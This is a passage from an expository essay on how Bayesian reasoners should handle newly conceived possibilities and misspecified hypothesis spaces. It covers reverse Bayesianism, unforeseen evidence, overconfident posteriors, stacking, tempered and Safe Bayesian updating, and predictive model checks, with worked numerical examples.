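Suppose that the cinema-goer knows the cinema's owner to be simple-minded. As soon as she thinks of language difficulty, she becomes 90% sure that tonight's film is in easy language. She expects 60% of films in easy language to be thrillers, but only 20% of those in difficult language. The probability of a thriller is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.56. It was 0.4 before, so she now thinks a thriller more likely than a comedy, although nobody has told her anything about the film. Given these expectations, the probability would have stayed at 0.4 only if she had thought easy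 and difficult language equally likely.

Another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples involves expansion. A man's partner says that she has to work late, and that evening he sees her go into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not merely close friends. Then someone points out that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. Suppose he had given the affair a probability of 0.8 and friendship 0.2, and now gives the party 0.5. If he divides the other 0.5 in the old ratio, the affair gets 0.4 and friendship without a party gets 0.1. But friends can plan a party, so friendship gets the party's 0.5 as well, for a total of 0.6. The ratio of affair to friendship has changed from 4:1 to 2:3.

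Another proposed counterexample comes from physics. Before Albert Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905, physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. The theory implies that it does not, so thinking of the theory, and later accepting it, changed the relative probabilities of the two answers. This is weaker evidence against the rule than the other examples. Physicists accepted relativity partly because of experiments, so some of the change was ordinary learning.

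The man in the party example can still satisfy a weaker principle, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. It requires a person's new probabilities, given that one of the old possibilities is true, to equal her old ones. Supposing there is no party, the man still thinks an affair four times as probable as friendship. But the cinema owner breaks this principle too. Every film in easy or difficult language was already on the list as a thriller or a comedy, so supposing that one of the old possibilities is true rules out nothing, and the principle requires the probability of a thriller to stay at 0.4. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person can break the principle when her awareness grows by expansion.

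### The other tenant and the other coin

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows that the rule can force a person to give a new possibility a probability of zero. A guest is staying in a flat that Bob rents and shares with his landlord. She hears singing in the shower and thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Bob is the only tenant she knows of, so she also gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the singer is a tenant. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant. If the landlord must stay as probable as Bob, and also as probable as "a tenant", then Bob and "a tenant" must have the same probability, which leaves zero for the other tenant.

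The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally probable and let the probability of a tenant rise. One might therefore try restricting the rule to pairs like the landlord and Bob, neither of whom could be the newly considered singer. Steele and Stefánsson have proposed a restriction that has this effect, though they did not design it for such cases.

Mahtani's next example is a counterexample to that restriction. A woman is watching someone about to toss a fair British ten-pence coin, and she believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She gives heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. She then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. Under the restricted rule, heads and "lion" have to stay equal, so giving Stonehenge some probability would push heads below 0.5, even though the new engraving gives her no reason to think heads is less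 likely.

| | Before | A sensible response | Pair that stays equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Landlord and Bob |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 | Heads and tails |

The two cases start with the same probabilities and have the same logical structure, so no rule that uses only those can give the right answer in both. They differ in the basis for the probabilities. The probability of tails is fixed because the coin is fair whatever its engraving, whereas the guest arrived at 0.5 for a tenant by counting the people she happened to know about.

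Mahtani explains the difference by the attitudes people have towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. A guest on her first visit to what looks like communal housing would hardly be surprised to hear another tenant shouting from the shower. A close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so their different reactions must come from something else in their states of mind. If the guest already gave some probability to there being another tenant, ordinary conditionalisation can account for much of the change in her beliefs, for example when an unfamiliar voice brings the possibility to mind.

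That account is convincing for tenants and coins, but Mahtani does not extend it to radically new concepts. It would be hard to say how surprised a physicist in 1831 was disposed to be by atomic physics. She also leaves open what should happen when someone thinks of a new possibility without new evidence and their other probabilities shift.

### Defending the rule

A defender of reverse Bayesianism could reply that the old statements have changed their meaning, so that "they are just friends" meant one thing before the man thought of the party and another afterwards, and the rule never applied to the pair he is comparing. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, because a theory of what a person should believe ought to follow that person's own view, and the man thinks he is asking the same question as before. Mahtani points out that if every new possibility changes the meaning of all the old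 statements, the rule has no ratio left to preserve.

Another reply divides the change into two steps. The cinema-goer first becomes aware of language difficulty and obeys the rule, which puts her in the middle column of the table above, with easy and difficult language equally probable. She then raises the probability of easy language from 0.5 to 0.9, which increases the probability of a thriller from 0.4 to 0.56. The arithmetic is correct, but Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step, since she learns nothing between the two. It would also be strange to say that she ever thought difficult language as likely as easy language, given her opinion of the owner.

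The two-step calculation can still help work out how much to change one's mind. In the master's thesis *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) accepts that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but argues that it can be part of a general procedure for revising beliefs even where it fails.

A third reply is that the cinema-goer had reasoned badly. She already knew that the owner was simple-minded, so she should have expected a simple film, and therefore a thriller, from the start. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have made this argument before she thought of language as something that could make a film simple or difficult. Like the inspector, she had the relevant evidence before she had the idea that made it relevant. The rule is safe only for people whose existing knowledge has no bearing on the new possibility.

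### One fixed space or a series of new ones

Some of this dispute depends on what a possibility is. Conditionalisation assumes a fixed space of possibilities, and expansion seems to break that assumption. De Canson denies that it does. In her example of the wrapped book, anyone who has an opinion about whether the book is a novel or poems also has an opinion about whether it is neither, just as anyone who thinks it may rain also thinks it may not, so "something else" was in the space from the beginning. When the recipient learns about short stories, she splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else again".

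On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, which means learning to distinguish possibilities that were previously lumped together. The space and every old statement stay the same, so the worry about changed meanings does not arise. The catch-all is then a permanent part of rational belief rather than a device for leaving room for future discoveries. The view still faces the difficulties of assigning the catch-all a probability.

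Steele and Stefánsson hold that the space of possibilities is replaced when awareness grows. They define a possibility as an assignment of "true" or "false" to each basic statement the person has in mind. Adding the statement "the language is easy" lengthens every assignment, so strictly none of the old possibilities survives, and there is no clear line between the beliefs that the change affects and those it doesn't. They doubt that anyone can make sense of "everything I haven't thought of", because that seems to require grasping the whole space and subtracting the known possibilities from it. They admit that a fixed space is more elegant. They also allow that a person may believe in a catch-all, but deny that rationality requires her to.

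The choice affects what people should pay for bets. Suppose the cinema-goer has no catch-all and pays a friend $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the film is a thriller. The friend then mentions dramas. Her probability for a thriller falls to 0.32, and she will sell the ticket back for $32. A friend who planned this could make $8 from her without knowing anything about the film. If she had kept 0.2 for "something else" from the start, drama would have taken its share from that 0.2. Her probability for a thriller would have been 0.32 before and after, and the friend would have gained nothing.

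The friend in this example has a motive for raising the new possibility, and that matters on either view. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers dealings in which one party can make the other aware of new possibilities. The listener may be able to infer from the speaker's incentives that some of these are not true, so the paper applies reverse Bayesianism only to those she cannot rule out in this way. Aronowitz argues more broadly, in *The Problem of New Theories*, that the probability a new theory deserves depends partly on whether people reached it by careful analogy or on a whim.

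Aronowitz also complains that Steele and Stefánsson's account is hard to test because it allows any ratio to change or stay the same. This is fair, but de Canson's account does not supply the missing guidance on when ratios should change. Reverse Bayesianism can be stated clearly with a fixed space, but that does not make it true. The cinema owner is still a counterexample with a fixed space, because language difficulty was a refinement from the start.

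### Evidence that nobody foresaw

People often learn of a new possibility and learn something about it at once. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) gives the example of a patient waiting for a diagnosis. He assigns probability 1/2 to having disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. The doctor phones to say that researchers have found two variants of C and his tests rule out the second. He can't conditionalise on this, because he had no probability for the second variant.

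Under Piermont's extended Bayesianism, the patient first extends his probabilities to the new distinctions without changing any of the old values, and then conditionalises as usual.

| | Before the call | Stretched over the variants | After ruling out C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| C1 | – | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| C2 | – | 1/8 | 0 |
| C in total | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/7 |

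The patient chose to split C's probability evenly between its two variants, and a different split would give a different result. If he had thought the second variant almost impossible, A would have stayed close to 1/2. If he had thought it almost the only form of C, A would have risen to nearly 2/3. Whatever split he chooses, the rule keeps A within that range and exactly twice as probable as B. In general, the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities may change only if the evidence excludes part of one of them, and then only in favour of a possibility that it leaves intact. If the evidence excludes nothing, the rule reduces to reverse Bayesianism.

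Bayesian rules give almost no guidance when the evidence cuts across every possibility the person had considered. Suppose somebody tells the cinema-goer that the film is in easy language before she has thought about difficulty. Both thrillers and comedies can be easy or difficult, and she may divide the probability of each between the two as she likes. If she decides that nearly all thrillers are easy and nearly all comedies difficult, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.4 to almost 1. With the opposite split, it falls to almost 0. The only constraint is that whatever she thought impossible stays impossible. Piermont regards such discoveries as paradigm shifts and thinks it right that Bayesian rules constrain beliefs so little in these cases.

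He also concedes that a new idea can change beliefs without excluding anything. A card player who thinks he and his opponent both know the rules may decide that she is irrational, because her moves make no sense. He then finds out that the game has two variants. Although he has learned nothing about the rules of either, he now thinks it much more likely that she is playing sensibly by different rules. Extended Bayesianism doesn't allow this change, or the cinema-goer's change of mind about thrillers, so it handles unforeseen evidence better than unforeseen ideas.

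### Expecting to be surprised

Someone who discovers something she had overlooked also learns that she overlooks things. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), by Joseph Halpern and Piermont, models people who can reflect on this. Unlike reverse Bayesianism, the model allows a discovery to make them less certain, because they don't yet know how to interpret the new idea, or more certain, because they learn something about what they had been missing.

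People can also expect to be surprised. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a conservationist in Australia, loosely based on events of the 1920s, who is deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She considers two possibilities: the moth eats the cactus, or it doesn't. It has not occurred to her that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but some other introduced species caused harm. Someone who knew about those cases could predict that she had probably missed a possibility, without being able to say which one.

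Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who anticipate discoveries of this kind. Each person assigns a probability to encountering a consequence she can't now describe, and a value to that consequence, although it may not exist. Suppose the conservationist values the foreseeable results of releasing the moth at 10 on average, and those of uprooting the cactus by hand at 8. She would then release the moth. But if she gives a 5% probability to the release having some unimagined result, which she values at −60, the release is worth only 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60, or 6.5, and she should keep uprooting the cactus by hand.

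*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø 2026) applies similar ideas to beliefs about cause and effect. In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting people to hunt the snakes and reduce their number. Instead, people breed cobras to collect the money, some escape, and the snakes multiply. The governor's theory gave this result a probability of zero, so he cannot update on it by conditionalisation. The model therefore gives him fallback beliefs for every observation he thinks impossible, and he cancels the bounty.

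The fallback beliefs are part of the researchers' description of how the agent will react, and the agent is not supposed to have them in mind. The model therefore describes well how someone changes theories, but it does not explain where the new theory comes from, since the researchers put the truth among the agent's fallbacks.

Their other main example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as the tribe's theory predicts. Only skipping the ritual could refute the theory, but the tribe has no reason to skip it while certain that the theory is true. The tribe is stuck like the agent with the dogmatic prior, which never made the one observation that would have corrected it.

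People who suspect that their theories are incomplete might escape. Halpern and colleagues add two quantities to the model: ξ, the person's probability that an action will produce something her theories can't explain, and v\*, the value she puts on such a discovery. An action is then worth

ξ × v\* + (1 − ξ) × (its value if her present theories hold)

Suppose the tribe value a future of rituals and sunrises at 100, with no chance of a surprise, and a future without the sun at 0. If they think skipping the ritual has a 10% chance of surprising them, they should skip it only if they value the discovery at more than 1,000. If the chance is 1%, they would have to value it at more than 10,000. This fits Halpern and colleagues' observation that the unknown attracts people mainly when the familiar options are poor.

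The model does not specify how to choose ξ and v\*. The conservationist could base ξ on the fraction of earlier introductions that had unforeseen effects, much as a hospital's records gave the doctor a rough value for x. Choosing v\* is harder because the model uses the same v\* for every action. A surprise from releasing an insect is usually bad news, but one from a small trial in a sealed greenhouse may be the most useful thing she could learn, so she would want to value them differently.

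## Learning from data when every model is wrong

A person who has not noticed that a hypothesis is missing keeps conditionalising over the ones she has. Suppose a statistician has a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time, and gives each a prior of 0.5. Her hypothesis space is misspecified because it does not contain the process that produces the data.

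Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After n tosses with x heads, the odds are 1.5 to the power of the lead of heads over tails, 2x − n. In 1,000 tosses, 516 heads is an ordinary result, one standard deviation above 500. It gives a lead of 32 and odds of about 430,000 to 1 that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. With 484 heads, the odds would be about 430,000 to 1 for the other hypothesis, which is also false. About a third of all runs of 1,000 tosses produce odds at least this high for one hypothesis or the other, and about half produce at least 7,500 to 1.

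More data make the problem worse, because the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses and the odds grow exponentially with the lead. Yang and Zhu (2018) calculate in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that the posterior stays between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27% of runs of 1,000 tosses, 9% of runs of 10,000 and fewer than 1% of runs of a million.

### The closest hypothesis on the list

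Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true probabilities of the possible observations are q₁, q₂, … and the hypothesis gives them probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the divergence is

D = q₁ × ln(q₁ ÷ p₁) + q₂ × ln(q₂ ÷ p₂) + …

The divergence D is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and the hypothesis that it lands heads 40% of the time, D is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.0204. The hypothesis of 60% has the same divergence. Each toss adds this amount, on average, to the logarithm of the ratio between the true hypothesis's likelihood and that of either false one. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the likelihood of a fair coin is about 730 million times that of either false hypothesis, but the statistician never calculates the fair coin's likelihood.

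Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a misspecified reasoner gathers on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. If D\* is the smallest divergence on the list, the posterior of any other hypothesis shrinks roughly in proportion to

prior × e^(−n × (D − D\*))

Suppose the statistician replaces 0.4 with 0.42. The divergence of 0.42 is only 0.0130, so after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses she favours it over 0.6 by about 1,700 to 1, and in the long run she becomes certain of it. When two hypotheses tie, as 0.4 and 0.6 do, the posterior may never settle. The lead in a fair coin's tosses switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so she will keep alternating between near certainty of one bias and near certainty of the other.

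Berk assumed that the observations were independent. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended the result to data with complicated dependencies. In his example, a machine in effect tosses a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails. The hypotheses are all the rules in which the probability of the next bit depends on some fixed number of preceding bits, as in context tree weighting. None of them is true, because the next bit depends on whether the current run of 1s has odd or even length, and someone who sees only the last ten bits, all 1s, cannot tell which it is. But rules with longer memories come closer to the truth, so the posterior keeps moving to them and the predictions keep improving.

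Shalizi found his results through an analogy with natural selection, in which hypotheses are competing types, likelihood is fitness, and selection can only favour types that exist. His theorems need conditions that link the prior to the process generating the data. He could not find conditions on the prior alone that guarantee convergence when the true hypothesis is not among those considered.

Even when the posterior settles on the closest hypothesis, that hypothesis may not be useful. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, fit a straight line to noisy data from a sine wave. As the number of data points increases from 15 to 50 to 250, the posterior concentrates on a narrower range of lines, although no straight line follows the wave. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write that the closest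 hypothesis may give wrong values for the quantities scientists care about, and may not give the best predictions, because the divergence is only one way to score predictions.

### Overconfident evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods often give evolutionary trees suspiciously high probabilities. Biologists use DNA from living species to work out the tree of their common ancestors, and many have used Bayesian methods since the 1990s. Each hypothesis combines a tree with a model of how DNA changes along its branches. The first such calculation, on 739 DNA sites from five species of great apes, gave a sensible tree a posterior of 0.9999, which Yang and Zhu call "uncomfortably high". Posteriors of 100% have since become so common that biologists often report only the lower ones. Some of the 100% posteriors must be wrong, because the same species can yield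 different trees, each with very high probability, when researchers change the model or analyse proteins instead of the DNA that encodes them.

To find out why, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA so that they knew the true tree. In one simulation, four species split from a single ancestor at the same moment. They compared only the three trees in which the species split in pairs, which left out the true one, and assumed that every DNA site changes at the same rate, although the simulated rates varied. The three trees were equally wrong, and with enough data one of them, chosen by chance, got a posterior near 100%, as in the coin example. Biologists might meet this version of the problem in their own work.

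A second simulation included the true tree, but one of its branches was very short and the assumption about rates was still wrong. With unlimited data, the posterior would favor the true tree. With 10,000 sites, the true tree had a posterior below 1% in 25% of the simulated datasets, and a false tree had one above 99% in 16.6%. The same thing happens with the coin when the hypotheses are 0.42 and 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of runs, and it takes more than 11,000 tosses for that figure to fall to 1%. So a Bayesian with a misspecified hypothesis space can become confident well before she has enough data for her conclusions to be reliable.

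These results make misspecification a plausible explanation of the extreme posteriors found with real data, but the simulations cannot show how much of the problem it causes. A rival explanation is that the models treat neighbouring DNA sites as independent and so count the same information several times. This double counting should be worst in genes, where sites interact most, but Yang and Zhu report that the posteriors are more extreme outside genes.

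Adding the missing tree to the list would fix the problem in the first simulation, just as adding the hypothesis of a fair coin would fix the statistician's. However, biologists may not believe that simultaneous splits occur, and the results then depend heavily on the prior probability they assign to such splits.

### When the posterior misses the closest hypothesis

Berk's result suggests that a reasoner whose hypotheses are all false will still find the best one available. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that she may fail to find it at any realistic sample size.

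In their simplest experiment, a computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. After heads, it picks x at random between −1 and 1 and sets y to random noise centred on zero. After tails, it sets both x and y to zero. The right curve for predicting y from x is therefore a flat line. The hypotheses are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, which include the flat line, and the flat line has a substantial prior. The only false assumption is that the noise is the same size for every point, when about half the points have none.

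With 100 data points, the posterior favours complicated curves that follow the noise, and its predictions are bad, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the right line and ought to be harmless. If the researchers delete those points, ordinary Bayesian updating works very well. In a related experiment on up to 50 or 100 variables, of which four mattered, the reasoner took longer to recover when there were more variables. When the assumption about noise was correct, the extra hypotheses did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, without proof, that the reasoner might never recover with infinitely many variables.

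Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the way the posterior averages over hypotheses. The wiggly curves all pass close to zero at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their average gives a narrow forecast at x = 0 and a wide one away from it. This forecast resembles the real data better than any single hypothesis does. The averaging does no harm if the goal is only to give high probabilities to what happens next, but it gives a bad answer to someone who wants to know the average y for each x. They admit that their experiment was "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this.

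### Three situations

In 1994, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced a classification that statisticians still use. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) define its three situations as follows.

- **M-closed.** The true model is on the list, although nobody knows which one it is.
- **M-complete.** The true model is not on the list, but the researchers have one that they believe. They use simpler models because theirs is too hard to calculate with or to explain.
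- **M-open.** The true model is not on the list, and the researchers cannot write it down, because they lack the time, the knowledge or the computing power.

The statistician would be in the M-closed situation if she added a fair coin to her list. An engineer who trusts a detailed simulation of a bridge, but uses simple formulas because the simulation takes a week to run, is in the M-complete situation. She can use the simulation to judge which formula is best. Physicists who compared the wave and particle theories with Brewster's dark lines were in the M-open situation, where they had only the data to judge which theory was best.

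The classification fits people who know which situation they are in. The doctor who gave a probability of 0.1 to an unrecognised disease does not know which one she is in. She thinks she is probably in the first situation, and the methods below work differently depending on whether she is right.

### Averaging models

Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to make predictions from several models. It multiplies each model's forecast by the model's posterior and adds up the results:

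forecast = P(M₁ | data) × forecast of M₁ + P(M₂ | data) × forecast of M₂ + …

Averaging the models' forecasts is the best method on average if the truth is on the list and the priors are right. Otherwise the weights still follow the posterior, so with enough data the average usually becomes one model's forecast. After 516 heads, the statistician's average forecast is a 60% chance of heads on the next toss.

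Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, explain that the weights in Bayesian model averaging are each model's probability of being the one true model, so more data can only make the method more certain which model that is. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), the usual programs for model averaging also assume that one of the listed models is true, and they start from a default prior over those models.

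Model averaging can fail even when the true model is on the list, because each model's posterior also depends on the prior for its unknown quantities. Yao and colleagues give the example of a quantity that the data place between −1 and 1. A researcher with almost no prior opinion about it might spread her prior over a range of about 10 or about 1,000. The estimate is practically the same in both cases, but the wider prior divides the model's posterior by about 100, because it puts nearly all of its weight on values that the data rule out. In one of their simulations, the true model was the largest of 15 on the list, and nearly every method eventually found it, but model averaging did not.

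### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as good as possible. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions.

1. For each model and each observation, fit the model to all the other observations and record the probability it gives to the one left out.
2. Find the weights, none negative and adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of these probabilities has the highest total logarithm over all observations.
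3. Fit every model to all the data and combine their forecasts with those weights.

In the coin example, leaving out a toss doesn't change either hypothesis's predictions, because neither has parameters to estimate from the data. If the hypothesis of 0.4 has weight w, the combined probability of heads is 0.6 − 0.2w. The total logarithm is highest when this probability equals the observed frequency of heads, x/n, so w = (0.6 − x/n) ÷ 0.2. With 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, w is 0.42.

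| Heads in 1,000 tosses | Posterior of the 60% hypothesis | Forecast from model averaging | Forecast from stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 484 | 0.000002 | 0.400 | 0.484 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 505 | 0.983 | 0.597 | 0.505 |
| 516 | 0.999998 | 0.600 | 0.516 |
| 700 | practically 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

As the tosses of a fair coin accumulate, the weights approach one half each and the forecast approaches 0.5, although neither hypothesis assigns that probability. In the last row, stacking does no better than model averaging because no mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 can reach 0.7.

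Mixing can also fail in subtler ways. Yao and colleagues drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1. Their eight models were bell curves of the same shape, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Model averaging ends up putting all its weight on the curve centred on 3, whereas stacking combines several curves. A 60:40 mixture of the curves at 3 and 4 has the right centre, but its standard deviation is 1.11. Its divergence from the true curve is about 0.011, compared with 0.08 for the curve at 3 alone, but no set of weights can recover the true curve exactly.

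Repeating a model does not harm stacking's forecasts. When Yao and colleagues kept adding copies of the curve centered at 4, model averaging gave that curve more weight each time and the averaged forecast got worse, while the stacked forecast stayed the same.

The method assumes that future observations will resemble past ones, since it scores each model by how well it would have predicted the past ones. It also needs many observations. In the simulations, the leave-one-out estimates were poor when there were fewer than five observations for each quantity to fit, and the weights could be unstable. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) lets the weights vary with the circumstances, so that a model can have a large weight where it predicts well and a small one elsewhere.

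Statisticians disagree about whether any of this departs from Bayesian reasoning. Three of them, in a comment that Gelman (2018) quotes in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, argued that the trouble with model averaging "is not a failure of Bayesian thinking". *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) partly supports them by proving that stacking approaches the Bayesian's best choice as data accumulate in the M-complete setting. The proof does not carry over to the M-open setting, because without a true model in which to calculate probabilities it is unclear what "approaches" would mean.

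Stacking also gives up the probability that each hypothesis is true, which Bayesians usually want. Its weights set how much each hypothesis contributes to a combined forecast. A weight of 0.42 on the hypothesis of 0.4 doesn't mean that the hypothesis has a 42% chance of being true, so a biologist who wants to know which tree is right can't use these weights to find out.

### Turning down the likelihood

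Another remedy leaves Bayes' theorem almost intact but trusts the data less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

posterior is proportional to prior × likelihood^η

If η is 1, this is ordinary updating. If η is 0, the reasoner learns nothing.

The method works well when the model exaggerates how much the data reveal. Suppose a chemist weighs a sample many times and assumes that the errors have a standard deviation of 1 milligram, when it is really 2. The range to which she gives a 95% probability will then contain the true weight only about 67% of the time, however often she weighs the sample. Setting η to 1/4 doubles the width of the range, which then contains the true weight about 95% of the time. But if her model also understated the precision of a second instrument, the same power would make that error worse. Jewson (2026) notes in the review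 *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a single power cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every quantity.

In the coin example, the odds after 516 heads are 430,000 to 1, and a power of 0.1 lowers them to less than 4 to 1. This improves the forecast from 0.6 to 0.557. But the problem returns with more data. A hundred times as many tosses typically produce a lead ten times as large, so after 100,000 tosses the tempered odds are typically as extreme as the ordinary odds were after 1,000. White and colleagues make the same criticism of tempered posteriors in general, which also contract as data accumulate and can still end up confident about a bad model.

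The chemist could choose the power because she knew the true errors. Grünwald's Safe Bayesian method learns it from the data.

1. Choose some candidate powers, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the observations in order. Before each one, calculate the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
3. For each hypothesis, take minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the next observation. This is its loss. Average the losses, weighted by the tempered posterior, and add the result to a running total.
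4. Use the power with the smallest total.

The third step averages the losses of the separate hypotheses, whereas ordinary Bayesian scoring takes the loss of their average forecast. The two are nearly equal if the posterior has concentrated on hypotheses that make similar forecasts. They were not in the polynomial experiment, because wiggly curves that predicted badly individually combined into a good forecast. Safe Bayes scores each curve separately, so it detects the bad ones and chooses a power of about 0.4. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, it did almost as well as ordinary updating when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong.

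Safe Bayes is designed to find the best hypothesis on the list, so it assumes that the best one is good enough for the purpose. It does not help the statistician with the coin, because her two hypotheses predict equally badly on average. Every power therefore has the same expected loss, and chance decides which power the method picks. The proof that Safe Bayes finds the best hypothesis also relies on the demanding condition that no observation can favour one hypothesis over another by more than a fixed factor. The proof applies to an average of all the posteriors calculated along the way.

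### Changing what counts as a good fit

A related group of methods replaces the likelihood itself. Jewson starts from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all the ways to distribute probability over the hypotheses, it is the one that makes the following total as small as possible:

average loss on the data + divergence from the prior

Here the loss is again minus the logarithm of the likelihood. This description doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, so it justifies the posterior as a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, even for a reasoner whose hypotheses are all false. The justification holds only for someone who agrees that this loss is the right measure of fit.

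Ordinary Bayesian updating uses a logarithmic loss, which goes to infinity as the probability of an observation goes to zero, so one bizarre observation can outweigh many normal ones. If a typist enters 1,000 instead of 10 for one of 100 measurements that are all close to 10, a model with bell-curve errors will estimate the quantity at about 20. Researchers can instead update with a loss that rises more slowly for extreme errors, which produces a posterior that largely ignores the typing mistake. But such a loss has no natural scale. Doubling it leaves the best estimate unchanged and makes the posterior much narrower, so researchers have to choose the scale, usually by checking how often the resulting ranges would contain the right value in repeated samples.

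White and colleagues use a newer approach that changes the first term in another way. It scores the forecast from the whole posterior instead of averaging the scores of the separate hypotheses. In the coin example this keeps the posterior spread over both biases, because the spread makes the forecast good. White and colleagues found that the approach can give more realistic uncertainties than ordinary updating in a model of pollution moving through the ground. Jewson calls the study of misspecified inference new and fast-moving, and adds that even very complex models may be misspecified.

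### Checking the model and building a better one

All these methods aim to get the best results from the hypotheses already listed. A predictive check tests whether the list is good enough, and it can show that something is missing even if no one knows what it is. Gelman and Shalizi describe the procedure.

1. Calculate the posterior in the usual way.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, and use it to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
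3. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the simulated datasets with the real one, by eye or by some summary number. If the real one looks very different, the model has failed.

The statistician who saw 516 heads is almost certain of a 60% bias, so nearly all her simulated datasets will have around 600 heads. If the bias were 60%, the probability of 516 or fewer heads would be about one in 20 million. She could not have seen this from her posterior odds of 430,000 to 1, because they only compare her two hypotheses with each other.

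Her choice of check matters. If she had instead counted how often heads follows tails or tails follows heads, the model would usually have passed. A 60% bias implies about 480 such changes and a fair coin about 500, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. Passing a check is therefore reassuring only if a model that was wrong in a way that matters would probably have failed it.

Biologists run such checks on their evolutionary trees. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* reports a slight mismatch between the shapes of the simulated and inferred trees in data on horseflies, which showed that the tree model was misspecified. The study's other tests, which check whether a method recovers values from data that the model generated, indicated no problem with the estimates.

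Researchers then respond to a failed check with what Gelman and Shalizi call model expansion. Gelman's research group studied how income affects voting in each American state. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the model's predictions against survey answers showed that this was false. The group let the effect of income vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, they applied the new model to separate ethnic groups, found that it failed there too, and expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

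For the statistician, expansion would mean adding a fair coin. With equal priors for the three hypotheses, its posterior after 516 heads is 0.999999.

Gelman and Shalizi give two examples that answer Salmon's worry that scientists can only judge a theory against a rival. Physicists around 1900 knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems, including with Mercury's orbit, before they had anything to replace it with. Today, physicists agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics cannot both be exactly right, because they are incompatible.

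The method uses the same data to fit the model and to test it, which critics argue makes it too lenient. Someone who then expands the model to fit those data risks giving a tailored hypothesis credit for what it was designed to explain, the problem that Sterkenburg and de Heide described. Gelman's group could test its expanded models on new surveys, but testing on new data isn't always possible.

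A Bayesian also cannot avoid the need for checks by listing every future expansion of the model in advance. Yao and Gelman describe a sequence of models in which each works for a while and then fails, and the next is designed to repair the failure. They call the latest failure "Cantor's corner", after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. They say that a program for analysing data automatically would need a part that finds faults in its own models. They acknowledge that the comparison with Cantor is only a metaphor, but Putnam's proof about computable methods of prediction establishes something close to it.

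Bayesians often defend their theory as consistent, since every belief follows by conditionalisation from one original set of probabilities. A person who rejects her model after checking it, and adopts one to which she had given no probability, breaks that rule. Yao and Gelman would rather break it than keep a bad model.

### What the probability of a false model means

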